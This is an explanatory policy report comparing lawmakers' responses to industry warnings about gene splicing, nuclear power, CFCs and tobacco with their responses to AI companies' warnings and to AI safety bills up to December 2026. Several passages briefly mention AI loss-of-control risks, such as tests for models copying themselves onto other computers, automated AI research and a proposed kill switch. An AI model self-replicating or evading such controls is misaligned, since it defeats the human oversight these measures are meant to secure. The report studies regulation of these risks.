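A private arrangement would be much riskier. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. An antitrust lawyer could see a promise to slow down if competitors do the same as an invitation to make a deal. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most who answered opposed a formal one but wanted regulators to explain what the companies may do together.

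## How lawmakers responded to makers' warnings before AI

Developers of other dangerous technologies asked governments to act long before AI companies did, and the results varied widely. Biologists warned about gene splicing, and Congress considered at least twelve bills but passed none. The makers of nuclear reactors said that an accident could ruin them, and Congress limited their liability. After years of resistance, DuPont supported limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and governments later banned the chemicals. Philip Morris asked for federal regulation of cigarettes and helped draft it.

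### Gene splicing

By the early 1970s, biologists could cut up DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Nobody knew whether *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumor virus, for example, might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also called for an international conference and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, to write guidelines.

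The scientists who gave this warning had no product to sell, and they were delaying experiments they wanted to do. They still had interests to protect. Many relied on NIH funding and could expect NIH to write rules they could live with. Two of them, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented one of the main splicing techniques. Stanford applied for a patent on it that November, which eventually earned Stanford and the University of California more than $200 million.

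About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, in February 1975. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The safest experiments required lab coats and no eating at the bench. The most dangerous of the permitted experiments required airlocks, showers on the way out, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. They also said that many of the hazards might prove smaller or less likely than they suspected.

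The meeting did not calm the public. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had mostly ignored gene splicing ran frightening headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months later. The law article *Germ-line gene editing* reports that Kennedy complained the scientists were making public policy in private.

NIH issued its guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. At first they bound only researchers with NIH funding, as Johnson (1982) explained to Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies chose to comply. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency paying for most of the research should not also regulate it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

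Members of Congress proposed much stricter rules, including licenses for laboratories and a complete halt pending a risk assessment. Kennedy's bill passed committee in 1977 and a House bill did in 1978, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber.

Some of the scientists who had raised the alarm now opposed these bills. By April 1977, Berg, Cohen and others had decided they had greatly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. In June, 137 people at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Universities lobbied too. Harvard wanted strong federal standards, while Cambridge, its home city, had set up a committee to inspect local laboratories. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that a House chairman, Harley Staggers, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Congressional staff said the draft contained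 errors, and Staggers accepted another version, which would also have overridden local rules.

New evidence then weakened the case for a law. In one experiment, NIH researchers put DNA from a mouse tumor virus into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and in 1981 it exempted experiments with the laboratory strain used in about 80% of studies. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a plan that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

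The guidelines did what the scientists had wanted, with fairly little delay to research. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, estimated in the foreword to a memoir by Fredrickson, the director of NIH at the time, that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. NIH also enforced the rules at least once, penalizing Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, through his grants after he tried gene splicing on two patients without permission in 1980. No laboratory accidentally created an epidemic in the next three decades, but that is weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one, since the danger may have been small all along.

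Some people now see Asilomar as a self-serving attempt to avoid regulation, a view raised at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. That view fits the lobbying of 1977 better than the letter of 1974, which drew attention to research that few politicians had heard of. In 1977, a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. Distillations, a history of science magazine, quotes his reply that it had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again.

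### Nuclear power

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the companies worried about who would pay for a serious accident. In March 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, published an estimate of the damage such an accident could cause, known as WASH-740. Congress's atomic energy committee had requested the study for a liability bill already under discussion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

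The study assumed a large reactor about 30 miles upwind of a major city. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, an accident there could, in the worst case, kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. The AEC also asked experts how likely such an accident was, and their guesses ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

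Multiplying those odds by $7 billion gives an average loss of between $7 and $70,000 a year, which any power company could have afforded. But a single accident, however unlikely, could bankrupt everyone involved, and private insurers offered only about $60 million of cover per plant. General Electric and Westinghouse, which made reactors, told Congress that they would not risk their companies on nuclear power without protection.

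With that refusal, the companies admitted a risk and asked for something valuable in return. They were probably also bargaining. EBSCO, a reference publisher, overstates the case in saying that fear of an accident kept every company from building a nuclear plant. Consolidated Edison had started building one at Indian Point, New York, in 1956, though it may have been counting on Congress to act.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Nuclear plant operators had to buy the available private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The act capped liability for both operators and suppliers at the combined total of $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the Atomic Energy Commission's worst case. The editors' summary of *The Price-Anderson Act* (Reitze and Rowe, 1987) describes the law as encouraging a new industry by giving it "relative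 immunity from liability".

An official estimate of thousands of deaths became an argument for limiting liability, rather than for keeping reactors away from cities or waiting for safer designs, because the AEC and most of Congress had already decided they wanted a nuclear industry. WISE International, an antinuclear group, accuses the AEC of using the study to rush the bill through. The committee's request for the study supports part of that accusation, but it also means lawmakers knew how far the damage could exceed the limit they were setting.

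The law succeeded as industrial policy. American companies built more than a hundred reactors, and in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that the plants in dispute would probably not have been finished without the law. The Court also upheld the liability limit. Congress intended the law to last ten years but has repeatedly renewed it, most recently until 2065.

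The law's protection of people who live near a reactor is harder to judge. In 1966 Congress made companies give up most of their legal defenses after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. A 1975 change made reactor owners contribute to one another's losses, and the total available has since grown to about $16 billion. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident cost insurers around $71 million, far below the limit. But Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. After an accident of that size in the United States, victims would have to rely on Congress to vote for more money. Companies also have less reason to prevent damage they will never have to pay for.

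The AEC's candor later hurt it politically. An update in 1965 raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, and the commission kept the results from the public until 1973. By then the original figures were well known. Time magazine wrote that these figures had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any critic's argument.

### CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing ozone would endanger everyone on Earth.

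The warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer came from outside the industry, and DuPont resisted it. The company had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and it helped pay for research. But it also asked Congress to wait two or three years, and warned about the cost to an industry that it said employed 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Greenpeace's case study *Du Pont* cites a 1975 trade magazine report that the company's chairman had called the ozone theory "a science fiction tale".

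Spray can makers began to abandon CFCs that year, and the US government banned most uses in sprays in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a lobbying group to fight them.

DuPont changed its position after British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The next year, two of its scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986, the company announced it supported an international limit on production. A year later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve production by 2000. In March 1988, an expert panel reported that ozone loss had already begun over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

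DuPont said it had simply followed the science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, thought the company's commercial interests had also shaped its policy. The ban on sprays had left American producers with too many factories, and after inflation the price of CFCs had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. They were also harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors. Customers had no reason to pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, but an international limit would push them to switch and bind DuPont's European rivals too.

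By the late 1970s, CFCs were earning DuPont little and its scientists had identified possible substitutes. The company still fought the EPA's proposal in 1980 and then stopped funding research on substitutes, so profit does not explain why it waited so long. Scientific uncertainty doesn't fully explain the delay either. Researchers still disagreed in 1986 about what had caused the ozone hole, but DuPont's own scientists had just predicted serious damage when the company pressed for a transition of 20 to 30 years. The EPA wanted to finish in ten years.

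The speed of the 1988 decision fits DuPont's account best. But the company could see that the panel's findings would lead governments to tighten the treaty, and it wanted credit for acting first. Both explanations are probably partly right, since new evidence made strict regulation likely and the prospect of selling substitutes gave DuPont a reason to support it.

Some events after 1988 went against DuPont's interests. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and set a date for banning the most widely used substitute, which also damaged ozone. Electronics companies, among DuPont's most profitable CFC customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

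The treaty worked well. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and richer countries promised to help poorer ones pay for the change. United Nations scientists estimated in 2022 that ozone over Antarctica would return to its 1980 level by about 2066. Some substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those as well.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

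Philip Morris sued to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the agency that power. But according to *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), the company had publicly said in February that it wanted some regulation, a few months after its new website acknowledged the scientific evidence on smoking and disease.

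McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the company's internal documents to find out why it sought regulation. Executives thought regulation was coming anyway and hoped a Republican Congress would pass milder rules than a later Democratic one. They also wanted Philip Morris to look like a normal, responsible company. In a poll the company commissioned in 2001, 50% of adults viewed Philip Morris unfavorably, but only 35% did after learning that it supported FDA regulation.

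Philip Morris also used twelve focus groups to test explanations for its change of policy. Participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones, so the company talked publicly about stability and predictability. Philip Morris made itself more believable by admitting it had a business interest, whereas speakers in the experiments on trust gained credibility by arguing against their interests.

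Philip Morris's lawyers wrote several model bills, and its lobbyists gave members of Congress wording to use. The company publicly distanced itself from a House bill it was privately helping to promote, so that it would not appear to be dictating to Congress. One of its lawyers told a congressman that opposition from other tobacco companies was useful because it kept the effort from looking "pro-tobacco". The company then negotiated for years with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a health group, over the version that eventually passed, according to PR Watch's *Philip Morris/Tobacco-Free Kids FDA Bill Resurfaces*.

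Congress passed the law in June 2009. It gave Philip Morris some of what it had wanted in 2001, but not everything:

| What Philip Morris wanted | What Congress decided |
|---|---|
| The FDA should not be able to eliminate nicotine | Agreed: the FDA can order a reduction, but not to zero |
| The existing label law should keep blocking some state lawsuits | Largely agreed, though states can now restrict where and how companies advertise |
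| Warnings should be text only and cover 25% of the pack | Refused: picture warnings must cover half of the front and back |
| Companies should be free to call cigarettes "light" | Refused, unless the FDA gives permission |
| The FDA should judge lower-risk products by their benefit to individual smokers | Refused: it must also consider the effect on the whole population |

Philip Morris's competitors thought the law would protect its lead. Oneindia (2007) reported that some people called an earlier version the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the company's main brand. R.J. Reynolds called it the most anticompetitive bill in decades, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Philip Morris sold about 51% of American cigarettes in 2009 and Reynolds's parent company about 28%, according to Investor's Business Daily. Advertising limits do little harm to a company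 with half the market but make it harder for smaller rivals to win customers. The law also let existing cigarettes stay on sale but required FDA approval for many new products.

Some public health experts disliked the law for similar reasons. In *Compromise or Capitulation?*, Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) welcomed its picture warnings and the new powers for states. But they thought that FDA regulation would make cigarettes seem more respectable, and they objected to giving tobacco companies and growers even non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. They also argued that supporters had settled for too little, because the main terms dated from years when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power and health groups could have asked for more after the 2008 election. Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case against the industry, so she knew the companies well but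 was not a neutral observer.

The law has worked slowly. Cigarette companies persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down the first picture warnings in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but further lawsuits were still delaying them in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. Congress banned other flavors but left the decision on menthol to the FDA, which proposed a ban in 2022 and withdrew the proposal in January 2025. Smoking fell from about 21% of American adults in 2009 to about 11% in 2023, but it had been declining for decades, so it is unclear how much of the drop the law caused. Philip Morris still had a little under half of the market more than a decade after the law passed and did not become a monopoly.

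### Comparing the cases

The outcomes differed partly because the people giving the warnings wanted different things. Four other features might also explain the differences:

| Case | Substitute | Who wrote the rules | Bystanders at risk | Independent evidence for the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Weakened bacteria for many experiments | NIH, starting from the scientists' proposals | Possibly the general public | Little at first, and later tests were reassuring |
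| Nuclear power | Coal and other fuels | Congress, with an atomic energy committee that favored the industry | People near or downwind of a reactor | Calculations, but no comparable accident |
| CFCs | More expensive chemicals, still in development | Governments, with lobbying from DuPont and others | Everyone | Incomplete in 1986, strong by 1988 |
| Cigarettes | Possible lower-risk products, with unproven benefits | Congress, after talks between Philip Morris and a health group | People breathing others' smoke | Overwhelming |

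Of the four cases, only the CFC rules ended a product, and only DuPont expected to profit by replacing its own. Having an alternative was not enough. Power companies could burn coal, but reactor makers wanted to sell reactors and the government wanted to invest in the technology. Philip Morris was interested in lower-risk cigarettes but also wanted to keep selling Marlboro.

In every case, the people who gave or accepted the warning influenced the rules, most visibly in details such as the protection for reactor suppliers and the ban on eliminating nicotine. DuPont probably had the least control over the result. It had to deal with many governments, European competitors and an EPA that wanted faster cuts, and no single legislature could give it the treaty it wanted.

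Bystanders were potentially at risk in all four cases, so that risk can't explain why the outcomes differed. It didn't guarantee them protection either, since the Price-Anderson Act took away their right to full compensation after a very large accident. When Congress passed the act in 1957, no such accident had happened, so there were no victims to object, while reactor makers could tell lawmakers exactly what they needed.

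Independent evidence seems to have mattered most after the first rules were in place. NIH relaxed its guidelines as experiments failed to find the feared danger, and governments tightened the ozone treaty as measurements confirmed the danger to the ozone layer. In both cases, officials could change the rules without starting again. Evidence had limited influence on the cigarette law. Congress did not need more proof that smoking kills, but tens of millions of Americans smoked, and lawmakers prohibited the FDA from banning cigarettes.

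These four cases can suggest explanations but are too few to test them. Even with only two possible values for each feature in the table, there would be 16 combinations, of which these cases cover at most four. The cases are also largely American, and they are famous because something happened afterward, so a maker whose warning lawmakers ignored would be much less likely to appear in such a list. Two of the cases don't involve an ordinary maker's warning, since the biologists had nothing to sell and a government agency published the nuclear estimate.

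It is also unclear how much the warnings changed what lawmakers did. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, while Philip Morris still opposed it. The EPA was already calling for an 85% cut in CFC production when DuPont changed its mind.

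## How lawmakers have responded to AI companies' warnings

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that AI could "go quite wrong" and that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. By contrast, DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for about a decade before supporting them, and Philip Morris had sold cigarettes for generations before it asked for a regulator.

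By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws to control catastrophic risks from AI, but Congress still had not. The companies that warned of catastrophe backed some of these measures, opposed others and often disagreed with one another.

### Altman's request for licenses

Altman's proposed agency would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. It would also set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. But Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

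Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published an outline for a licensing law in September 2023, but Congress did not act on it. In July 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary promises of safety testing from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October he ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used, and to share their safety test results. Because this was an order and not a law, Donald Trump could cancel it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", although he had proposed something close to it in 2023.

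### OpenAI and the European law

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when Altman testified. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In a paper sent to European officials in September 2022, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high risk", the category with the heaviest duties. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not place them in that category. Altman had said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act, but he took this back within days.

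OpenAI was asking for strict rules on future models while objecting to strict rules that lawmakers were about to apply to its current ones. These positions did not strictly contradict each other. The paper came before ChatGPT, and a company can think that GPT-3 needs light rules and that much stronger models need a license.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the market, a power that goes beyond anything in American law. The Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, so the companies' warnings did not start this process.

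### A veto in California, then three state laws

In February 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which came closer than any earlier American bill to acting on the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety had published that statement, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill.

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. If a violation led to harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation.

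OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that it could drive engineers out of California and that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked Wiener to remove a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After Wiener made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. Amodei was the only one of the three chief executives who had signed the extinction statement to give the bill even qualified support. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies in an open letter.

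Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in 2025, drawing on a report by experts Newsom had appointed. The bill neither banned dangerous releases nor required audits. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not and asked Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by following federal or European rules. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

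In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releases of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thought that version was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after lawmakers agreed to replace most of it with text modeled on California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

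| Bill | Developers covered | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Those training models with over 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no unreasonably dangerous releases | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Those training models with over 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
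| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and the leading companies now take in far more.

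In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which contains the first audit requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic had helped pass the laws in all three states. Wired reported in April that OpenAI had supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would protect developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in damage, provided they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. Its liability protection resembled the one that reactor makers won in 1957, although OpenAI was not threatening to stop building without it.

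### Federal opposition to state laws

While states were writing these laws, Republicans in Washington tried to stop them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the administration for a federal law that would override state rules, and in May the House voted to ban most state regulation of AI for ten years. Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and told officials to consider withholding some broadband money from states that had them.

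The administration softened its stance in June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. A new order asked but did not require companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a frontier model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026).

Amodei responded that month with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he asked for much more. He proposed that outside experts test every sufficiently large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Amodei said Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency because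 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so stricter laws might have missed them. He now thought the evidence was clear enough, and promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals.

### Congress and the warnings of September 2026

Members of Congress reacted the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, Axios reported. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused AI companies of racing blindly to build "a death machine". Representative Don Beyer, also a Democrat, hoped that "warnings like these" would persuade colleagues to regulate AI quickly. Even Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race with China, called the risks frightening and said that AI needed guardrails.

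Three days later, Amodei published his essay on slowing down AI development, which proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei said none of this meant halting training, and he asked governments to make the first step compulsory for all AI companies. Altman agreed that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", ABC News reported.

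Republican leaders rejected compulsory limits. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought talk of extinction was overstated and that companies could slow themselves down if they wanted to. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had hardly discussed the subject at its weekly policy lunch.

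A company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, so Johnson's suggestion faced the same antitrust problem that had led Amodei to request a narrow waiver. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers suing the companies cited this sequence of events as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk and went ahead.

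The administration was no more sympathetic. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want antitrust exemptions and new regulations at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the industry as seeking a *broad* exemption from Congress and regulators, which differs from what Amodei had publicly requested. Critics outside the government also objected. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The companies had not received a waiver by early December.

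### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an order replacing the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration announced an accord with the AI industry the same day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Within a week, Trump had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

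The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an outside auditor, and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. All of this is voluntary, and Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

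Ferguson distrusted the companies' request to coordinate, but as one of the task force's vice chairs, he now helps run their meetings with the government. His involvement does not exempt them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that informal approval by officials does not protect competitors. Hiring auditors is unlikely to create antitrust problems, but an agreement to delay products could.

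### Anthropic's draft and the bills of December

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

The draft was also weaker than what Amodei had proposed in his June essay. He wrote that private evaluators should work under government authorization and inspection, but the draft did not require them to be licensed. His proposal would have let the government block a model on the basis of outside tests. Under the draft, the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before blocking a model, which would be very hard to do for an unreleased one. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, possibly including ones Anthropic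 had helped to pass. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough."

At least some of the gap between the two proposals could have an innocent explanation. A bill needs Republican votes and a president's signature, and a company might circulate a modest draft because it thinks nothing stronger can pass. But Anthropic made only the stronger proposal public, and outsiders learned about the weaker one from a leak.

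In November, Amodei moved back toward strict rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His five principles for a law included risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

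| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who would test models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before any release of an advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
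| Limits on the speed of progress | No | No | Yes, if the regulator orders them |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. The SAFE AI Act goes further by letting the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect allow the regulator to ban fully automated AI research. They mainly objected that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

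None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed in July, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Obernolte has not joined the revised version.

The proposals also have very little time left, because unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Democrats will control that Congress, but Trump can veto what they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

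### Political spending

AI companies and their leaders have also tried to influence who writes the laws. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors a single national policy over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Meta set up its own groups to support state candidates friendly to AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

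Brockman's donations are personal, so they do not show OpenAI's position. Still, OpenAI's chief executive was warning about losing control of AI while its president was funding a campaign against the sponsor of a law on that risk. Anthropic's spending fits its public statements better.

*Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a complaint that the industry spends "huge amounts of money on defeating anybody who wants legislative regulation". It is hard to tell how much this spending has changed, because a politician who stays quiet for fear of it leaves little evidence. But New York still passed the RAISE Act, and members of Congress still wrote tougher bills after the midterms.

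### What the warnings caused

The state laws were not passed when the warnings were loudest. Newsom and Hochul signed theirs in late 2025, during a relative lull in warnings, and Illinois enacted its law before September 2026. The warnings of 2023 probably helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda, and the Center for AI Safety connects that year's statement directly to SB 1047. After that, whether a bill became law depended more on persistent sponsors and on what two governors would sign.

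Members of Congress had also been working on AI before the September warnings. A House bill introduced on 25 June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous activity (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July, and its requirements included independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

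Much of the activity in September was lawmakers promoting bills they already had. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, renewed his campaign for a required "kill switch".

The warnings seem to explain why lawmakers responded that week. They reacted within about a day of Coxon's post, and Beyer explicitly cited it. But they might have paid much less attention without the summer's hacking incidents. Congress is also normally away in August, so September would have been its first real chance to respond to those incidents anyway.

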